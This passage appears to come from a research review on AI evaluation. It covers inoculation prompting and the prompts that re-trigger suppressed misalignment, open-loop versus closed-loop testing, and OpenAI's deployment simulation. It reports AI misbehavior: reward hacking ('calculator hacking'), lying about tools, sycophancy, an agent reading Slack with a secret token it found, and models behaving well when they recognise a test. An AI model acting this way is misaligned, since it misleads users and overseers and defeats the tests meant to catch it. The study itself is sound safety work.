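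Some of this benefit may come from the change of prompt itself. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven earlier experiments on smaller models. In some of them, a fixed prompt unrelated to the bad behavior also suppressed it. Replacing the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings often weakened the suppression. They conclude that a model can tie whatever it learns, including skills the developer wanted it to keep, to any fixed pattern in its training data. They could not determine how much of the benefit this explains, and each result came from a single training run.

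### What brings the behavior back

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, the method's inventors, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), had already found that a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code could still show misalignment when given the system prompt "You write secure code".

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt asked it to be truthful or "maximally truth-seeking", while the original GPT-4.1 and a copy trained on secure code did not. These prompts are a better test than the training prompt, which openly asks for malice.

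In another experiment, the bad data consisted of 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the trained model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. To inoculate against this, the researchers added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of ten models, this suppressed the claim when they were tested without a system prompt, but restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the claim back at substantial rates.

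Results varied widely between training runs. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and made others produce the claim 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought back the persona. The choice of inoculation prompt therefore matters, but the experiments do not show how to choose a safe one.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts act as triggers. They compared a model's internal activity under each new prompt with its activity in the inoculated training examples. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. For a model inoculated against writing in capitals, text similarity did not help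 predict the triggers (−0.24), but internal similarity still did (0.90). The result is only a correlation, and developers need to know the training context to use it.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on text from another source, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning used the model's own outputs and included written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences with a dataset of deliberately wrong trivia answers. After GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when it was given the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning elicited no misaligned answers. Training on the model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

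Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with reasoning lowered the rate under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same data with the reasoning deleted, leaving only the final answers and empty reasoning tags, lowered it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself may account for only a small part of the improvement.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues did not. The training rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model for dangerous advice. Inoculation prompting usually kept the misalignment from spreading to ordinary prompts, but it failed in at least one run.

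The paper's own method replaces the English prompt with an invented token. Before post-training, the model trains on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a context marked by this token. It then trains on risky advice in that context. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after supervised fine-tuning when prompts did not contain the token.

| System prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
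|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The token's name contained the word "quarantine". Under the last prompt, the model's rate of misalignment was 49%, close to the 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning without the special documents. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the rate was 2% or less under all four prompts.

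### Narrowing or removing the trigger

If a model learns cues from contrasts in its data, a developer can supply better contrasts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) take a small set of examples known to be free of the bad behavior, pair them with many different ordinary prompts, and repeat them until they make up a quarter of training. Only the remaining examples get the inoculation prompt. In all six experiments, the bad behavior appeared less often under prompts that did not ask for it. The bad behavior appeared more often when bad examples slipped into the clean set.

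This narrows the trigger, but users can still activate it by typing the inoculation prompt. Africa and Holmes therefore use a trained token that the developer deletes before deployment, so users cannot type it. Given an English inoculation prompt, a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method and 0.1% of the time after Africa and Holmes's. But the behavior is still in the model, and an automated search with access to the weights found prompts that restored much of it in two of three models. The method also failed against sycophancy and harassment.

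In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use removable weights instead of a prompt. They first train a small set of extra weights to produce the bad behavior, attach them during the main training and discard them afterward. The simplest version left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also kept less of the desired behavior.

The most direct repair trains the model to behave well when the trigger is present. Gautam and Shah describe this work in a 2026 post, and it also appears in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). Their procedure has three steps:

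1. Collect about 200 answers from the inoculated model without the inoculation prompt.
2. Put the inoculation prompt back in front of the same questions.
3. Train the model to give its earlier, well-behaved answers anyway.

The experiments used three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Before the repair, models trained on reckless sports advice gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. After the repair, the rate was close to zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead gave only a partial improvement, so the gain did not come from extra training alone. The repair also worked on most of 17 related prompts, although an open request for malice still had some effect on the models trained on medical and financial advice.

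These results support the view that models learn context as a cue, because 200 good examples containing the cue nearly removed the problem. But this repair requires knowing the cue. With inoculation prompting, the developer wrote the cue and can include it in good examples. When bad examples enter a large dataset by accident, nobody may know which feature sets them apart, and Dubiński and colleagues consider it unlikely that a developer would guess it.

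## Tests on fixed data and systems that act

Ordinary tests miss conditional misalignment when their prompts lack the cue that triggers it. A test can also miss bad behavior because the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs. In open-loop evaluation, software gives a model the same series of recorded situations whatever the model does, and compares each output with the recorded one. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's output changes its next input, in the real world or in a simulation.

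Open-loop tests of driving models are cheap, repeatable and safe because they use recorded data. But their scores can greatly overstate or understate how well a model drives.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models steer a car from camera images, ten times a second. Both are tested on a recording of a driver who always kept to the middle of the lane. On every image, both models steer too far left, by enough to move the car 2 centimeters sideways. Their outputs on the recording are identical, so any open-loop score will be identical too.

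The models differ only when the car is off-center. Model A makes the same error wherever the car is. Model B makes the error but also steers back by a tenth of its distance x from the center:

A: x_t₊₁ = x_t + 2  B: x_t₊₁ = x_t + 2 − 0.1 · x_t

| Steps | Distance in the recording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| 10 | 0 cm | 20 cm | 13 cm |
| 50 | 0 cm | 100 cm | 20 cm |
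| 100 | 0 cm | 200 cm | 20 cm |

After five seconds, model A is a meter off-center and leaving its lane. Model B settles 20 centimeters off-center, where its correction cancels its error. The recording contains no off-center images, so no score computed from it could distinguish the models. A real model might do worse than model A, because its errors could compound as the images became less familiar.

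### Steering error and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models in CARLA, a simulator of city driving. They measured each model's steering error on recorded drives, then had the model attempt 25 trips in a town and weather it had not trained on. The table shows how strongly steering error correlated with the share of trips completed among the better half of the models.

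| Open-loop measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| The same, on drives with random disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error, forward and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice between left, straight and right, forward camera | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that squared error accounted for only about 15% of the variation in driving success. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees after it has turned off course. Adding these images strengthened the correlation considerably, which suggests that ordinary recordings lack the situations that follow a mistake. Changing the error measure also strengthened it without any new images, so missing situations were only part of the problem.

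Codevilla and colleagues compared two driving models with similar average errors. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. On the recorded data, the main visible difference was one large steering error during a turn, which hardly affected the average.

### When better prediction goes with worse driving

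The disagreement was even greater on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) used it to test planners, the programs that choose a car's path. The open-loop score measures how closely a planned path matches the human driver's over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score depends on collisions, progress, comfort and speed while the planner controls the car. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

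| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM (fixed rules for following the car ahead) | 38 | 77 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, with short simulations to choose between paths) | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with learned long-range adjustments) | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver's path | 100 | 80 |

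PDM-Open predicted the human driver's path better than any other planner, although it receives no information about other vehicles. Over eight seconds, a driver's path depends mostly on the route and the car's current motion, so a planner can predict it well without being able to avoid a collision.

PDM-Hybrid did well on both scores because of a peculiarity of the simulator, whose car uses only the first two seconds of each planned path. Dauner and colleagues therefore kept PDM-Closed's plan for those two seconds and used a learned model to adjust the rest. The adjustment doubled the open-loop score without changing the driving, so half of PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score came from predictions the car never used.

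The human driver's recorded path scored 94 in closed-loop driving when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. It scored only 80 when the other cars reacted to their surroundings, because the traffic no longer matched the recording.

Newer open-loop tests predict driving performance better. NAVSIM checks whether a planned path is safe and makes progress, instead of only measuring its distance from a human's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight methods' published NAVSIM results with their closed-loop scores on another benchmark, Bench2Drive. The rank correlation was 0.90, although some methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks. NAVSIM's collision measure alone had a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.83 for its progress measure. Very cautious planners ranked high on NAVSIM but lost points in closed-loop driving for going too slowly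 or running out of time. The sample was small and included only leading systems, so the result is little evidence of how well NAVSIM would detect a bad one.

*DriveE2E* (2025) evaluated five models with open-loop and closed-loop tests. The same model did worst on both, but the best model differed. An open-loop test may therefore be good enough to discard weak models but not to choose between strong ones. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers support any claim about driving with both a test on real recordings and a closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

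Closed-loop training is a natural remedy because it lets a planner practice in the situations it causes, but learned planners still struggled with situations absent from their training data even with closed-loop training in the experiments in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan paper. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes better closed-loop behavior as the goal of additional training for driving models. It treats open-loop scores as only a supporting indicator because they cannot measure accumulated errors, interaction with other drivers or recovery.

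### Saved pages and live websites

Researchers have made the same comparison for agents that use websites. Mind2Web contains more than 2,000 tasks with saved copies of the pages a person visited. At each step, the agent sees the saved page and must choose the same action as the person. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) tested agents on 90 of these tasks, both on saved pages and on live websites, where a person judged whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers updated dates in the tasks and replaced tasks that were no longer possible.

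| Agent | Saved pages, no errors allowed | Saved pages, one error allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct (GPT-4 with vision) | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the item it wants to click | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct completed 3 of the 90 tasks on saved pages and 34 on live websites. The open-loop test on saved pages greatly underestimated the agent because an agent on a live site can take a different route from the person who recorded the task. The two tests also ranked models differently. FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on similar recordings, beat GPT-4 on saved pages but lost narrowly on live sites, completing 8 tasks to GPT-4's 12.

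Saved pages also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded solutions. They built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge how six agents did on it. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four completed about 30% each.

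Developers had reported success rates near 90% for some web agents on the WebVoyager benchmark. But WebVoyager also uses live websites, so the lower scores on Online-Mind2Web do not show the effect of testing agents on live websites instead of fixed data. Xue and colleagues attribute the lower scores to harder tasks and stricter judging. Closed-loop tests can also overstate an agent's ability. A simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web.

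The best agents have since improved a lot. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a leaderboard run by a company, listed a top score of 97.0% in April 2026, for a system from Browser Use. But scores from different judges are hard to compare. In Xue and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o as the judge gave Operator 71.8%, over ten points more than the human judges did.

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent agents on a corrected version of the saved pages and on Online-Mind2Web. Some used UGround, a separate model that finds where to click.

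| Agent | Steps correct on saved pages | Tasks completed on live websites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with UGround | 36.2% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 with UGround | 40.1% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 47.0% | 29.7% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5% | 28.0% |

The columns measure different things, so only the agents' rankings can be compared. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored well above GPT-4o on saved pages but completed about half as many live tasks. Saved pages may be more useful for tracking a single model during development. In *BrowserForge* (2026), additional training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0% to 45.1% on saved pages and from 29.3% to 38.0% on live sites.

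Developers can also train web agents in closed loop. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent trained by reinforcement learning on live websites after a modest amount of supervised fine-tuning. According to the paper, the key ingredients include this initial fine-tuning and a reliable judge of whether each run succeeded. Live sites have no recorded answers to compare with, so the quality of the training depends on the judge's accuracy.

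### Unrecorded states and uncredited actions

Open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree because a model's own actions may lead it to states that the recording lacks, and because a recording usually contains only one correct action per step when several would work. One of Dauner and colleagues' nuPlan scenes shows both problems. IDM took a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, so it scored low in open loop and high in closed loop. PDM-Open took the human's lane, but its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

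Yang and colleagues combine the two reasons in one formula. Let H be the number of steps in a task and M the open-loop score, meaning the probability that the agent chooses the recorded action, averaged over the recorded states. Let η be the probability that it chooses a different action that is also valid, and C the largest factor by which it visits any state more often than the recording does. If every failed run contains at least one invalid action, then

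probability of success ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

The last factor is the agent's true error rate in the recorded states. The table shows the formula's results for three invented agents on a ten-step task, all with the same open-loop score of 70%.

| Other valid actions (η) | Largest excess of visits (C) | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1 | 80% |
| 28% | 3 | 40% |
| 10% | 1 | None |

The open-loop score alone therefore provides very little information, because neither η nor C can be computed from it. The formula also guarantees nothing if the agent reaches a state that is missing from the recording, as model A did in the steering example.

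Accepting more than one action per step should fix the problem of uncredited actions. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) tried this for agents that operate phone apps. Annotators, helped by language models, listed every valid action they could find at each recorded step, an average of 2.95. If the agent chooses any of them, the software counts the step as correct and moves on to the next recorded screen. The researchers ran the same GPT-4.1 agent on 105 tasks under four kinds of evaluation.

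| Evaluation | All tasks | Tasks with simple screens | Tasks with complex screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded path, one valid action per step | 16.2% | 20.9% | 29.2% |
| Recorded path, several valid actions per step | 34.0% | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Live app, automatic checks | 30.6% | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| Live app, human judges | 32.3% | 46.5% | 17.4% |

When the open-loop test accepted just one valid action per step, it found half as many successes as human judges did. Accepting several valid actions brought its overall success rate close to theirs. Im and colleagues describe this as 94.7% agreement with human evaluators, but the figure compares only the overall rates, not the verdicts on individual tasks.

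On tasks with complex screens, the success rate on the new test was almost three times the rate the human judges found. Im and colleagues explain that annotators tend to record the shortest route. An agent that chooses a valid but longer route gets credit for that choice, and the software then returns it to the recorded route. In the live app, it would have to finish the longer one. Only 16 tasks had complex screens, so the size of the error is uncertain, but the overall rates match closely partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

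A fixed test can also understate an agent's ability, because the agent cannot recover from a mistake if the states that follow it were not recorded. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same model consistently did better in live phone apps than on recorded tasks, where one wrong step means failure. Recovery matters less when an agent is allowed few steps. *OpenCUA* (2025) found a clear correlation between live success within 15 steps and scores on an open-loop test that accepts several actions as correct.

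These studies measured ability rather than misalignment, but a safety test on recorded transcripts could go wrong in the same ways. An agent might behave well at every recorded step, but break something early in its own run and then hide the damage. The transcripts never contain that situation. A test that accepts only refusals will also count an agent as unsafe for asking a supervisor first.

### Simulated users

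Live tests are expensive, hard to repeat and sometimes risky. In the SeeAct study, a person watched every live run to stop the agent from placing orders or changing accounts. Developers therefore often test agents in simulations, where another language model plays the user. The simulated user responds to whatever the agent writes, so the agent's output affects the input it receives next.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests such as returns and order changes. The agent was always GPT-4o. Changing only the simulated user raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader could easily mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

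For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, measured by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of the tasks. The table shows results for the American participants.

| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
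| Fourth-hardest level | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The averages were fairly close, but the typical difference at a given level was 15 points. Part of the difference on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks would have gone better in new runs even with the same simulated user. This explanation works less well for the tasks at 60%, where success with people was much lower, but each level contained only three tasks.

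Testing with a single simulated user also hides differences between people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

Simulated users included polite phrases in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with each group and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users, but 24% of those with people. Most failures with people came from the user's side, for example through misunderstandings or incomplete requests. A developer who relied on the simulation might work on the agent's accuracy when customers needed it to handle unclear requests better.

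A simulator therefore replaces the gap between recordings and real use with one between simulation and real use. Training in the simulator could widen this new gap, because the agent would adapt to simulated users who are unusually polite and precise. Driving simulators have a similar problem. *Towards learning-based planning* warns that nuPlan's simulated traffic follows rules much like IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. The advantage seems to have been small in Dauner and colleagues' tests, since IDM scored 76 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements and 77 when they followed IDM's rules.

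The study of simulated users covers one agent and one kind of task, and its participants were following written instructions rather than shopping for themselves. It still gives reason for caution about other results that depend on simulated people, including the 39% drop that Laban and colleagues found in split conversations and the rates of misconduct in Lynch and colleagues' staged scenarios. Developers can reduce the problem by using several different user models and checking a sample of the results with real people. In the study, telling the simulated users to be less polite also brought results closer to those of the groups that the simulated users had represented worst. OpenAI avoids inventing the user's messages by replaying real conversations, but a recorded user cannot respond to a new reply.

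## Replaying real conversations to predict deployed behavior

Testing a model in conversations with real people can still miss bad behavior. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users. The company has since developed a test that replays recorded conversations using an unreleased model to predict how often it will misbehave once released.

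### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, aiming to please users even when this did them no good. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

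The update had gone through OpenAI's usual tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of questions on ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |

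None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users approved of it, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause it. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A flawed reward can teach a model to flatter even when training closely matches deployment. The length of the interaction may also have played a part, because a thumbs-up rates a single reply and flattery may do its harm over weeks. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback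 and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The weaknesses of the tests explain only why OpenAI did not catch the problem. The A/B test was realistic because it used real users and conversations. But it measured ratings, preferences and usage, which are close to the signal that training had just begun to reward, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval. A good test must therefore measure the behavior in question in realistic contexts. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

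### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's newer method is called deployment simulation. Suppose a user asked an older model about a medication, received an answer and then asked a follow-up question. The simulation keeps the conversation up to the follow-up question, deletes the older model's reply to it and has the new model reply instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the whole procedure, which works as follows:

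1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, with identifying information removed.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. Let the candidate model write the next reply.
4. Have an automated auditor search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and add any it finds to the list of behaviors to track.
5. Write fixed instructions for a grader, another model that labels each reply, for every behavior on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
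6. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The forecast can differ from the real rate because some contexts become more or less common after release, much as contexts differ between training and deployment. A test made of deliberately difficult prompts has a very different mix of contexts from real use, so it can show that a model fails on such prompts but not how often users will run into the failure.

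Replay is an open-loop test, but it avoids one weakness of the tests on saved web pages, because the grader judges each reply directly instead of comparing it with a single recorded answer. Replay could also help detect conditional misalignment, because a topic or format that triggers bad behavior will appear in the sample about as often as in real use, even if nobody has guessed that it is a trigger.

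### Forecasts for GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that users had with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. These users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 behaviors, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about tools.

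They made forecasts for the three later models and compared them with forecasts based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common.

| Change in the real rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging prompts |
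|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Any size | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The results in the first row depend on a few cases. Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. Without those cases, simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the baseline 7 times out of 10. Developers also find out only after release which changes were large, so they cannot tell in advance which forecasts the 92% applies to.

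Predicting the actual rates is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
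| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, but got the direction of change wrong in the last three rows. Over all 20 behaviors, it did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). That assumption is hard to beat because many rates hardly changed between the two models. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the assumption for 8.

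Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results, so the final forecasts were blind, but not all of them preceded the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. After seeing the GPT-5.4 results, the team corrected two errors that had made the simulation look better than it was. With those corrections, the simulation estimated rates better than challenging prompts did in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8, and the team advises against treating the corrected result as confirmation.

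### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. OpenAI classifies this as a form of reward hacking. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations from this period.

When the researchers later ran the automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, it found the behavior, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. This is encouraging because no one would have needed to write a test for it in advance. But this is a single, fairly common behavior, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

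Calculator hacking also led to the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 21 times higher. To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The full error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (replay on GPT-5.2's conversations / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

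The first ratio measures the effect of using older conversations. The second compares the same model on the same conversations, so it measures how far the simulation differs from the real product. The largest errors came mainly from the second ratio. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

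In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it saw no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series. OpenAI could not fairly compare the previous release's ChatGPT forecasts with real rates, because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime. The public can use forecasts to check a developer only if the method stays the same long enough for someone to score them.

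### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder for agents, because their next step depends on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, the tool simulator, write the response to each tool call. They gave it four aids:

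- the original run, so that an identical call can return an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

The test used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its Codex agent. A language model acting as judge saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four aids, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell the runs apart. A stronger model might notice differences that this judge missed.

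OpenAI has since used the method for three releases. The table includes figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Serious misbehavior here means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

| Model | Simulated run picked as the real one | Forecast of serious misbehavior, compared with the previous model |
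|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5% | No change (0.01% for both) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | More |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 53% less |

When OpenAI monitored employees' real use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw an increase similar in size to the forecast. However, some of the replayed tasks came from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than predicting from the older model's runs alone.

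To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with it and with GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, although the user had not clearly permitted this.

### Evaluation awareness

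Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a test misleading, since a model may behave well only because it expects someone to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate depended partly on the model recognizing that it was being tested. Replaying real conversations should reduce this problem because real users wrote the prompts.

Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI had earlier found that metagaming became more common during reinforcement learning aimed at improving abilities. The ranges in the table cover different groups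 of tests.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

By all three measures, replayed conversations resembled real ones far more than the alignment tests did. The model identified most tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

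However, in this comparison GPT-5.2 replayed conversations from its own deployment. Before a release, the candidate model continues an older model's conversations, and it might detect that it did not write the earlier replies. The averages also cover mostly ordinary conversations, so awareness could be higher in the few that could lead a model to misbehave.

The results for Astra are less reassuring. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. OpenAI regards the judge's 42.6% as better evidence of realism, because several models produced the original runs. OpenAI also repeated its comparison of the two models using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

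This check cannot detect awareness that a model leaves out of its reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models, and that its reasoning less often reveals misbehavior. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside organization, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

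### A history the model did not write

In a replay, the earlier replies are off-policy data from an older model. The simulation could therefore miss a bad habit that feeds on itself. As an invented example, suppose a new model flatters the user in 1% of replies when its previous reply was normal, and in 90% when its previous reply was flattering. If the older model never flattered anyone, replay will find a rate of 1%. In a long conversation with the new model, the share p of flattering replies settles where

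p = 0.01 · (1 − p) + 0.9 · p

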